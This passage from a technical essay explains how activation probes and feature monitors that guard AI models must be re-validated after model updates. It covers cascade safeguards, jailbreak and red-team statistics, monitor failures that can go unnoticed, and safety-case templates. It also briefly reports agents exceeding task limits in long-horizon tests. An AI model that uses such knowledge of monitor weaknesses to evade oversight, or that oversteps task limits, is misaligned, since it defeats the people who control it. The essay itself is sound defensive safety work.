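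One way to avoid searching for counterparts is to use a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once so that each feature has a direction in each model. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that the usual training method can make a feature appear to exist in only one model when it exists in both.

Another option is to realign the new activations with the old ones, as with a probe, and keep using the old dictionary. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used similar maps to move dictionaries between models of different sizes. Realignment left many probes with the wrong alarm rate, so T would need to be reset here too.

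### Extra checks after an update

A feature monitor needs the same tests as a probe, including detection on labelled harmful prompts, plus three that concern the dictionary and the label:

- Reconstruction error: run the same prompts through both models and calculate the share of variance that the dictionary fails to explain, Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Report tokens with unusually large norms separately, because a few of them can dominate the result.
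- Firing rates: count how often each monitored feature fires on the benign and harmful reference prompts, and how many features fire per token. When Kissane and colleagues moved their Gemma dictionary to the chat model, the number per token rose from 39 to 219, a clear sign of trouble.
- Labels: collect the texts on which the feature now fires most strongly and ask someone who hasn't seen the old label to write a new one. Then test whether the new label predicts which other texts make the feature fire.

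A feature's label needs testing because a plausible description is easy to produce. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who got convincing automatic labels even for models with random weights. Paulo and Belrose tested each label on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. This procedure is simple enough to repeat after every update.

Whether the monitor passes should depend on how well it detects, because reconstruction error is a poor guide to detection. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries for a fine-tuned model had much lower reconstruction error than dictionaries for its base model, but the base model's dictionaries were far better at detecting machine-written text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values matched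 fully trained ones on some reconstruction measures. Like the similarity measures, reconstruction error can be a reason to investigate a monitor but not a reason to pass it.

### A feature monitor in production

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor in commercial use that detects personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the monitor and calls it the first known use of sparse autoencoders for guardrails by a business. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses the feature values at each token to classify the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

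Goodfire couldn't train on customers' real data, so it trained the classifier on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones. The feature classifier generalized better to the real messages than classifiers that read activations directly. Goodfire notes that most earlier studies found no such advantage, and suggests that the large gap between synthetic and real messages, the Japanese text or the smaller dictionary might explain the difference. A fine-tuned text classifier did as well as the feature classifier on one measure and better on another.

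The most important design choice for re-validation is which model the monitor reads. Its features come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has fixed weights and runs alongside the model that answers customers. Rakuten can therefore replace the answering model without changing the score a given message gets. Goodfire tested the change from synthetic to real data, not a change of model. If Rakuten replaced or quantised the Llama model, the monitor would need all the checks above.

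This arrangement requires an extra run of an 8-billion-parameter model on every message, although Goodfire says the total cost is 10 to 500 times less than asking a large language model to do the same job with similar accuracy. Like a separate text classifier, it has no access to the answering model's activations. This would matter for detecting deception by that model, though it hardly matters for finding a phone number in a customer's message.

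## Retesting the complete safeguard on the new model

A monitor is usually one stage in a larger safeguard, so it can pass all its own tests and still leave a service badly protected. After a model update, the developer also has to test the stages together on the updated model.

### A probe in front of a larger classifier

The safeguard that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the probe-and-classifier arrangement introduced earlier. The probe scores every exchange (the conversation together with the reply) while the model is still writing, and a second classifier reads the text of any exchange that scores above a threshold. Anthropic made this classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system then combines the two scores and refuses the exchange if the result is too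 high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can have many false positives because it passes exchanges on for a second check rather than blocking them. During the trial in December 2025, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, those rates would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

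Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared this design with three others that read only text. The table shows how much compute each design uses relative to the oldest, which is set to 100.

| Design | Model guarded | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
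| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Most of the final saving comes from using a probe in the first stage. In the third design, a small language model screened all traffic and passed on about 10%, and this screening accounted for 77% of the cost. A probe does the same screening at almost no cost.

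The red-teamers looked for a single method to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The probe design has the lowest rate of serious attacks, but one success is too few for a firm ranking. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, but there would still be one or none about 12% of the time.

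The guarded model also changed between exercises. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues think this hardly affects their comparison of the first two designs, because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. That argument is weaker for the last design, whose probe depends on the guarded model's activations.

### A probe that can decide alone

Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement, a cascade with two thresholds, on cyberattack prompts. The cascade clears a prompt if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. Only the prompts in between go to a language model, which classifies them according to written instructions.

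Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the results are errors on test sets, not refusal rates on live traffic.

The probe and the language model, Flash, had different weaknesses. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further study missed 2.4% of the jailbreak prompts, and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Neither is reliable against a persistent attacker. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

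Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. A cascade or a combined score can benefit from this, but an update can change which attacks the probe misses. Testing the probe and the classifier separately won't show whether they now miss the same attacks.

### What a frozen first stage does to the whole system

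Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, nearly all of them benign. Its probe passes any exchange that scores above a threshold to a text classifier, which catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives. The company then updates the model but leaves the probe unchanged. The table applies to this service two of the changes that Shire and Kim measured on Mistral models.

| Model | Benign exchanges passed on per day | Harmful exchanges flagged by the probe | Harmful exchanges caught by the system |
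|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base | 100,000 | 40% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, instruct | 1.5 million | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 100,000 | 74% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 6,000 | 36.5% | 35% |

In the first update, the probe's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 15%, and the text classifier gets fifteen times as much work. If the company doesn't have the computing capacity, it has to delay replies, or block or allow exchanges without a second check. False refusals would probably rise too, from 1,000 to 15,000 a day if the classifier wrongly refuses 1% of the benign exchanges it receives. The increase could be smaller, since the additional exchanges may look less suspicious to the classifier.

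Such an update would also eliminate much of the computation saved by the probe. The second stage accounts for nearly all the computation in Anthropic's cascade, so the total is roughly proportional to the share of traffic passed to that stage. If that share rose fifteenfold, the total would rise from 3.5 to about 50 on the scale of the earlier table.

In the second update, the complete system's detection rate falls from 0.70 (0.74 × 0.95) to 0.35 (0.365 × 0.95). Even a perfect text classifier couldn't raise the rate above 0.365, because it never receives the other harmful exchanges. The second stage's workload also falls by 94%. A company that tracked only costs and false alarms would think the update had improved the safeguard.

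Combining the scores, as Anthropic does, makes the final decision depend on the probe in a second way. Suppose the system refuses exchanges with a final score of at least 2, and a harmful exchange gets 3 from the probe and 1.5 from the classifier. Its final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1.5, or 2.33, so the system refuses it. If an update lowers the probe's score to 2 and the classifier's score stays the same, the final score falls to 1.78 and the system allows the exchange. This can happen even if the probe still passes the exchange on to the classifier, so the developer has to check the final threshold as well as the probe's own.

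The two-threshold cascade is more exposed to false positives because the probe can flag a prompt without a second check. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the thresholds are 1.4 and 3.09. The probe sends 8% of benign prompts to the language model and flags 0.1% outright. If every score rises by 0.5, the probe sends 18% and flags 0.48%. On 10 million benign prompts, the number flagged outright rises from 10,000 to 48,000.

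Running several first-stage classifiers in parallel can limit the damage when one of them misses an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system in which some topic classifiers read activations and others are updated versions of those used with earlier models. A conversation goes to the second stage if any of them flags it. Suppose the classifiers carried over from earlier models catch 80% of harmful exchanges, make errors unrelated to the probe's and aren't affected by the update. When the probe's detection falls from 74% to 36.5%, detection by the whole first stage falls only from 95% to 87%. However, the false positives from all the classifiers add up.

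### How a safer model can hide a worse monitor

A harmful reply reaches the user only if the model writes it and the monitor misses it. Testing the complete system therefore measures the model's refusals and the monitor's detection together, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of a set of cyber jailbreaks and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Suppose each model had the cascade from the Mistral example, which caught 70% of harmful exchanges before the update and 35% after it. If refusals and detection were independent, the older model would let through 41% × 30%, or about 12% of attacks, and the newer one 8.5% × 65%, or about 6%.

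The complete system would stop more attacks even though its monitor had become half as good at catching them. But if someone found a way around the new model's refusals, 65% of those attacks would get past the monitor, compared with 30% before. A developer should therefore test the model without the monitor, the monitor without relying on refusals, and both together.

### What only fresh red-teaming can show

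In a fresh round of testing, people and automated attackers try to defeat the complete safeguard on the new model. This can reveal problems that any set of stored prompts would miss, including old attacks that have become more dangerous.

Some attacks make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A developer might reasonably dismiss an attack whose results are too poor to be useful, but the same attack could produce useful instructions on a more capable model.

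The standard for a serious attack can also change. In Anthropic's exercises, the standard depended on how much detail a model without safeguards gave. To apply the same standard to a new model, the developer first has to find out what that model can do without its safeguards.

If the new model refuses a request that the old one answered, an attacker may break the task into smaller questions or continue for many more turns. The previous exercise didn't include conversations like these.

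Longer inputs create a similar gap because a probe that catches short attacks can miss most long ones. If a new model accepts longer inputs than the old one, good results at the old length are little evidence that the probe will work on the longer inputs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, for example, shortened exchanges to 20,000 tokens when comparing probe designs.

New tools can require the safeguard to be retested even when the model stays the same. OpenAI ran further tests on GPT-6 Astra for a product called dots, which uses the model as an always-on agent with access to email and other services. In one test, the agent had to keep to the limits of each task in a series. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks between the first and last from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. The test measured the agent's behaviour, not an internal monitor's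 performance, but a monitor tested only on short series would have been exposed to fewer of these violations.

The safeguard can also differ between products that use the same model. OpenAI has a separate monitor for misaligned behaviour, which reads Astra's written reasoning and actions. It can pause a conversation in some products, but for certain API requests it can only alert the customer. OpenAI doesn't apply it to one older API. A successful test in one product therefore doesn't show that the safeguard works in another.

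Attackers also find new methods between releases. OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on established attacks didn't produce a successful exploit on its benchmark either. But when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found jailbreaks that these tests had missed and that got the model to help develop exploits. It then added mitigations.

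### How much red-teaming is enough

A short exercise that finds nothing is weak evidence. The oldest design in Anthropic's comparison let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a new system has a lower rate, a developer would need about 160,000 attempts with no serious attack getting through. At the pace of the Sonnet 4.5 exercise, which took an estimated 1,736 hours for 198,000 attempts, that would take about 1,400 hours.

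This calculation treats attempts as independent, but a skilled attacker learns from failures. The result also depends on who takes part. Against the third design, participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all the forbidden questions in similar detail to an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

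Testers use their time better when they have more information. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and its outside testers could tell which stage had blocked an attempt. Knowing which stage blocked an attempt is especially useful after an update. If the text classifier stops every attack and the probe flags none, a record of blocks by stage will show that the probe has stopped working.

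Few companies could spend 1,400 hours testing every adapter or quantised copy, so it makes sense to save the largest exercises for redesigned safeguards and for models with new capabilities, tools or input lengths. A smaller update still needs some fresh attempts to defeat the safeguard, especially if the probe has failed its own tests or the developer has refitted it.

### What a stored red-team set can stand in for

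Developers can rerun stored attacks on every candidate model to test for known weaknesses. This takes little effort and allows a direct comparison between versions. If an old attack succeeds again, that can be enough to stop a release without a new testing exercise.

Sets of saved attacks are less suitable for showing that a new safeguard is better, because developers often keep the attacks that defeated the old one. Suppose the old and new safeguards each stop 99% of all attacks, and their failures are independent. If the set contains only attacks that defeated the old safeguard, the old one stops none of them and the new one stops 99%. The new safeguard looks far better, although the two are equally good.

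The same problem affects the comparison between Astra and Sol. OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of its earlier models are expected, because the prompts were designed to jailbreak those models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. A stored set of attacks should also include some that failed on the old system, some developed against other models and some never used in training.

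### What developers disclose at release

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, OpenAI states that its activation classifiers are "trained and tuned separately for each model" because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore doesn't simply reuse the old classifiers. Tuning presumably includes setting the thresholds, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

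OpenAI first deployed its safety system based on these classifiers with GPT-5.6, and uses it for higher-risk cases. When a classifier detects a suspicious pattern, the system stops showing the reply while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the reply resumes. A false positive can therefore interrupt a reply without causing a refusal, so a company would need to measure both interruptions and refusals after an update.

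OpenAI also reports that it repeated its red-teaming for Astra. One measured part of the automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under test. Four private organisations tested the safeguards as well, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These results combine the model's refusals with the safeguards' blocks, so they don't show how much each contributed.

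OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it added to the same card on 22 September. It says they have the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Its general statement about activation classifiers implies that any model using them gets its own classifiers. But the safeguards summary for these two models gives scores only for the models' own responses, and doesn't mention retrained classifiers, new thresholds or red-teaming of the complete system.

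Anthropic has published detailed figures for one safeguard, the cascade on Sonnet 4.5. The Claude Fable 5 system card reports internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards. When classifiers detect cyber use, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 is therefore part of Fable 5's safeguard, and replacing it would be another reason to retest the system.

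Companies sometimes describe what their safeguards should block without saying whether they have changed the monitor. Anthropic describes the safeguards for Claude Sonnet 5 as similar to those for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It says that those for Fable 5.1 should block the same risky exchanges as those for Fable 5, except that users can now look for vulnerabilities in source code. A company could implement either policy with a frozen probe, a refitted probe or a new classifier. Anthropic was clearer about changes to its monitors for Opus 4.6, when it announced six new probes.

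A change in policy can also make published alarm rates hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, and the new model came with looser cyber rules. According to NeuralTrust, these rules let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still block such searches in compiled programs. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the rate at which safety classifiers intervened on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. The looser rules could explain much of this fall, but so could a more accurate probe or one that misses more attacks. To separate these explanations, a developer would have to publish false-positive and detection rates on prompts whose correct label is the same under both sets of rules.

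## Writing re-validation into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and some AI developers have started writing them too. For a monitored model, the safety case can record which version the test results came from and which changes would invalidate them. Without that record, a developer can approve an updated model based on test results from an earlier version.

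### The parts of a safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires a valid case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. Under either definition, showing that a system is safe in one setting doesn't show that it is safe in another.

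A safety case has five main parts, illustrated here for a monitor:

- Claim: the statement the developer wants to support, such as "the monitor flags at least 70% of harmful prompts".
- Evidence: test results, inspection records or expert judgements.
- Argument: the reasons why the evidence supports the claim.
- Assumption: something the argument relies on but does not prove, such as that the test prompts resemble real attacks.
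- Defeater: a fact that would undermine the case if it were true.

Some defeaters contradict the claim, for example when a later test finds that the monitor flags only 40% of harmful prompts. Others discredit the evidence, such as when someone learns that the canary set leaked into the training data. A model update raises a different doubt, because the old test was sound and its result is still true of the old model, but the result may no longer apply to the model in service.

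### Where a new version enters the argument

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a complete case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a class of risks above a set limit. They support it with three further claims:

1. The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
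2. With the safeguards in place, and with the developer following set procedures, this help does not push the risk above the limit.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

Most of the evidence supports the second claim. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. An "uplift model" then converts the delay into an estimate of risk. Suppose a novice needs r answers and could use Q a day from an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards takes a total time E(r), then

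p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success, after a given time, without and with safeguards. If a novice needs 100 answers at 5 a day, the work takes 20 days. If evasion adds 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 80 days, and many would give up before then. Now suppose an update weakens the monitor and evasion takes only 20 days. The total falls to 40 days, more novices persist that long, and the risk rises. A developer who left the old 60 days in the calculation would not notice.

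One supporting claim is that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as those tested. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues state that the two differ only in how often the developer patches newly found weaknesses. After a model update, a similar statement that a frozen monitor has the same probe and threshold would not establish this claim, because an identical monitor lost half its detections between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct.

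The missing assumption is that the monitor performs at least as well on the new model as on the old one. Once the developer writes it down, it becomes a claim that needs its own evidence, which the developer can get by re-validating the monitor.

Some evidence remains valid after an update. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and they point out that a developer has to do this only once for a given set of checks. Test results for a text classifier that reads only prompts also remain valid. Keeping the evidence for each safeguard separate therefore helps, because an update then invalidates only the parts that depend on the model.

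In the example, the developer also retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. The classifiers are separate from the assistant, but if the developer replaced them with a probe on the assistant's activations, the model the probe reads would be updated every day.

### Keeping the case current

Makers of autonomous vehicles have a similar problem, since they update the software in cars already on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists continuous updates among the causes that can invalidate a vehicle's safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires makers to track safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the safety case still holds.

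*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) distinguishes leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, from lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions. For a monitor, the share of canary prompts flagged is a leading indicator because it can fall before anyone is harmed. Confirmed misuse that the monitor missed is a lagging indicator.

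A single bad event does not necessarily invalidate a safety case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped develop UL 4600, explains that a case may allow for one incident in 100 million, so the maker has to check the whole fleet's record for a trend. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that should catch at least 70% of attacks. If investigators learn of 20 attacks from sources other than the monitor, 6 misses would be consistent with the claim, but 12 would cast serious doubt on it, because a monitor that catches 70% of attacks would miss 12 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

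*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applies these methods to AI. It proposes a system that links the claims in a safety case to indicators and to the current state of the model, so that the developer can find and revise the affected claims when something changes. For an internal monitor, the simplest link is a version number. If the model in service differs from the one named in the evidence, the claim is unsupported until someone repeats the tests.

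The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a more general procedure, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, whose five principles form a step-by-step plan. Clymer and colleagues follow the plan from its first step, a statement of what the safeguards must achieve, to its last, the safety case itself. They also keep the red team working after release. In a separate account of its testing, AISI notes that outside developments, such as the discovery of a new way to get round safeguards, can matter too. A developer may therefore have to reopen the case even if the model hasn't changed.

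### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for its results on tasks). Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

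The guidelines include several provisions that a re-validation rule also needs. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers should review the case and each should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists further headings on written dissents, rollback and remaining risks. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

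However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. They are still relevant to internal monitors because OpenAI uses activation classifiers during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that run on every token the model generates and pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators. If this produces a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

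Training continually changes the model's weights, so these classifiers read a slightly different model from the one they were fitted to. OpenAI does not explain in that post how it keeps them calibrated during a training run. If a monitor failed closed, staff could face many more urgent alerts and might start dismissing them too quickly. As a precaution, developers could save a copy of the model at regular intervals and run the benign and canary sets on each copy.

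By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before a model advances. This process is close to what re-validating a monitor requires, but a review between stages would not by itself catch a change within a stage, such as quantising a model that is already on sale.

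### A fragment for one monitor

The company, versions and results in the following example fragment are invented. The monitor is a linear probe that reads prompts to a chat service and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier, which catches 95% of the harmful prompts it receives.

The company first decides that the complete safeguard must catch at least 65% of harmful prompts. The probe must therefore flag at least 0.65/0.95, or 68%, of them, which the company rounds up to 70%. The service gets 10 million prompts a day, nearly all benign, and the text classifier can check 150,000 of them, so the probe may flag at most 1.5% of benign prompts.

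| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the versions listed below, the probe flags at most 1.5% of ordinary benign prompts and at least 70% of harmful prompts in each of three categories. Each figure holds with 95% confidence. |
| Versions | Model 4.0 with 16-bit weights and no adapter; tokeniser 2; chat template 3; probe 7 at layer 18, with its scaling statistics; threshold 2.31. A hash identifies each file. |
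| Evidence, 3 March | The probe flagged 50 of 5,000 benign prompts that did not set the threshold. The rate is 1.0%, with an upper bound of 1.3%. |
| Evidence, 4 March | The probe flagged 160, 154 and 166 of 200 canary prompts in categories A, B and C. The lowest rate is 77%, with a lower bound of 71%. |
| Evidence, 10 March | A red team tested the complete safeguard on model 4.0. |
| Assumptions | The benign set resembles current traffic. Nobody has trained the model or the probe on the canary prompts. |
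| Changes that void the claim | Any change to the weights, including an adapter; numerical precision; tokeniser, chat template or default system text; any part of the probe or its threshold; maximum input length; available tools; the definition of a harmful prompt. |
| Events that require a review | A newly discovered way round the safeguard, a leak of the canary prompts, a marked change in traffic, or six months without a new test. |
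| Pass lines after a change | Both bounds in the claim still hold. No category falls by 10 points or more on the same prompts. The false-positive rate is more than half its old value. |
| If a test fails | Hold the release and keep model 4.0 in service with probe 7. If the new version is already live, roll it back. If 4.0 is unavailable, run the text classifier on all traffic, with extra capacity. |
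| Signatures | The probe's owner, the release manager and the head of safety. Any of them can refuse. |

The last pass criterion covers a monitor that has begun to raise suspiciously few flags. A stricter safety case would correct for testing three categories at once by using wider bounds or more prompts.

The fragment supports one claim in a larger case and does not by itself show that the service is safe. The larger case also needs evidence about the text classifier, the model's refusals and how they work together.

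A company that adapts someone else's model may find it hard to get the right signatures. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues expect the developer of a frontier system to explain why the system is safe enough. They count fine-tuning as part of development but leave out downstream companies that build products on the system. If such a company adds an adapter, the original developer's signature covers a model that is no longer in use. The company should sign for the adapted version itself, and its contract should require the supplier to notify it of changes.

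### A fine-tuned release

The company now gives model 4.0 another round of safety training and calls the result 4.1. The weights have changed, so the claim is void. The engineers run the same prompts through 4.1 and apply the frozen probe.

| Version tested | Benign flagged (of 5,000) | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, original probe | 50 | 160 | 154 | 166 | Pass |
| 4.1, frozen probe | 130 | 172 | 165 | 176 | Fail: too many false alarms |
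| 4.1, new threshold | 52 | 158 | 142 | 165 | Fail: detection too low in B |
| 4.1, refitted probe | 49 | 164 | 159 | 168 | Pass on these tests |

The frozen probe catches more harmful prompts than before, but it would send about 260,000 benign prompts a day to a text classifier that can check only 150,000, so the release is on hold.

The engineers reset the threshold on the benign reference set, and false alarms return to normal. Detection in category B is now 71%, but the lower bound is about 65%, so the company can't claim at least 70% detection with 95% confidence.

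They then refit the probe and test it on 200 canary prompts per category that they had held back. Detection in B is 79.5%, with a lower bound of about 74%. But the refitted probe is a new monitor, so the red team's report of 10 March does not cover it. The company keeps 4.0 in service until the red team has tested 4.1 with the new probe. The signatories then approve a new fragment with updated versions and dates.

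If the developer had asked only whether the release made the monitor less sensitive, the first test on 4.1 would have been reassuring. Someone could also have quietly raised the threshold and shipped the model. The fragment prevents a quiet threshold change by voiding the claim whenever the threshold changes.

### A quantised release

A month earlier, the company had also made a 4-bit copy of model 4.0 to reduce its costs. The copy had the same training but different numerical precision, so the claim was void for it.

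The frozen probe flagged 41 of 5,000 benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.8%, and 157, 152 and 164 canary prompts. The lower bound in category B was just above 70%. Every test passed, so the company kept the probe and its threshold. It also replayed the red team's stored attacks and made a few new attempts instead of repeating the whole exercise. The signatories approved a separate fragment for the quantised copy.

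Duan's results on quantised models make this outcome plausible, but they concern ranking and don't justify skipping the tests.

### The cost at a fast release pace

Re-validation takes time, and developers update their models often. OpenAI acknowledges in its November post that its new safety requirements slow down releases. In August, it estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. A company under competitive pressure might reasonably ask whether every small update needs another set of tests.

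The basic tests, however, take little compute. The fragment requires 5,600 prompts. At 500 tokens each, they total 2.8 million tokens, about as many as three of the longest prompts in Google DeepMind's tests. Fresh red-teaming, labelling new replies and running large sets of very long inputs take more work or compute, but not every update needs all of them.

A company can therefore set a minimum for each kind of update:

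| Kind of update | Minimum before release |
|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Compatibility check, benign count, canary detection in every category, replay of stored attacks and a few fresh ones |
| New template or configuration | The same tests, plus benign prompts that sound harmful and a sample of long inputs |
| Fine-tuning or an adapter | All monitor tests, new replies if the monitor reads them, and a short red-team exercise |
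| Refitted probe, or training against the probe | Full validation as a new monitor |
| New capabilities, tools or input length | Full validation and a full red-team exercise on the complete safeguard |

An update that fits several rows goes in the most demanding one, and an update that fails a test moves to a more demanding row. The size of the update should not decide the row, since even a very short fine-tune can badly disturb a monitor.

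This approach has some precedent. AiNews reports that OpenAI was expanding its automated evaluations in 2025 to cope with more frequent model updates, while experts continued to investigate some questions in depth. For daily updates like those in Clymer and colleagues' example, only an automated test is realistic. The developer could run the benign and canary sets every night and release the new weights only if the monitor passes on both.

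Small test sets can delay releases unnecessarily. Suppose a probe's true detection rate in a category is 77%. With 200 fresh prompts, the lower bound of the estimate would fall below 70% about 30% of the time, and the company would hold the release. With 800 prompts, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Collecting more prompts once could prevent many later delays.

### Tests that become routine

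People who run the same test every week may stop thinking about what it means. Engineers learn which prompts usually cause trouble, managers expect a pass, and signing off becomes a formality.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway. A developer could easily make the same assumption about a monitor that has passed its last ten tests.

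One remedy is for someone outside the release team to occasionally submit a model with a deliberately damaged monitor, such as one whose threshold is too high, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers approve the model, the process isn't working. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that developers practise their response to a new weakness before release.

Asking someone to argue against approval also helps. OpenAI's guidelines include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine a project has failed and explain why. For a monitor, the dissenter might notice that the benign set contains no long coding tasks, even though customers now use the model mainly for those.

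These measures don't remove the problem, but a routine test is better than an excellent one if the company would skip the excellent one. Even a routine count would have revealed the failure in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

### Developers who choose their own pass lines

A developer can always pass by setting an easy target, and even a formal standard may leave the choice of target open. UL, which publishes UL 4600, states that the standard does not define pass or fail criteria for safety or acceptable levels of risk.

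Pass lines are easier to challenge when they are derived from a higher claim. In the fragment, the 70% follows from the decision that the complete safeguard must catch 65% of harmful prompts. An outsider can dispute that 65% without knowing how probes work. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model could in principle connect the 65% to an estimate of harm, but they warn that its inputs are highly uncertain. The calculation can therefore show what the figure depends on, but can't settle what it should be.

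Once the signatories have approved the pass lines, changing one should require the same signatures and a written reason, so that a company can't turn a failure into a pass without leaving a record.

Outside assessors are a stronger check. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models, safeguards and safety cases. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

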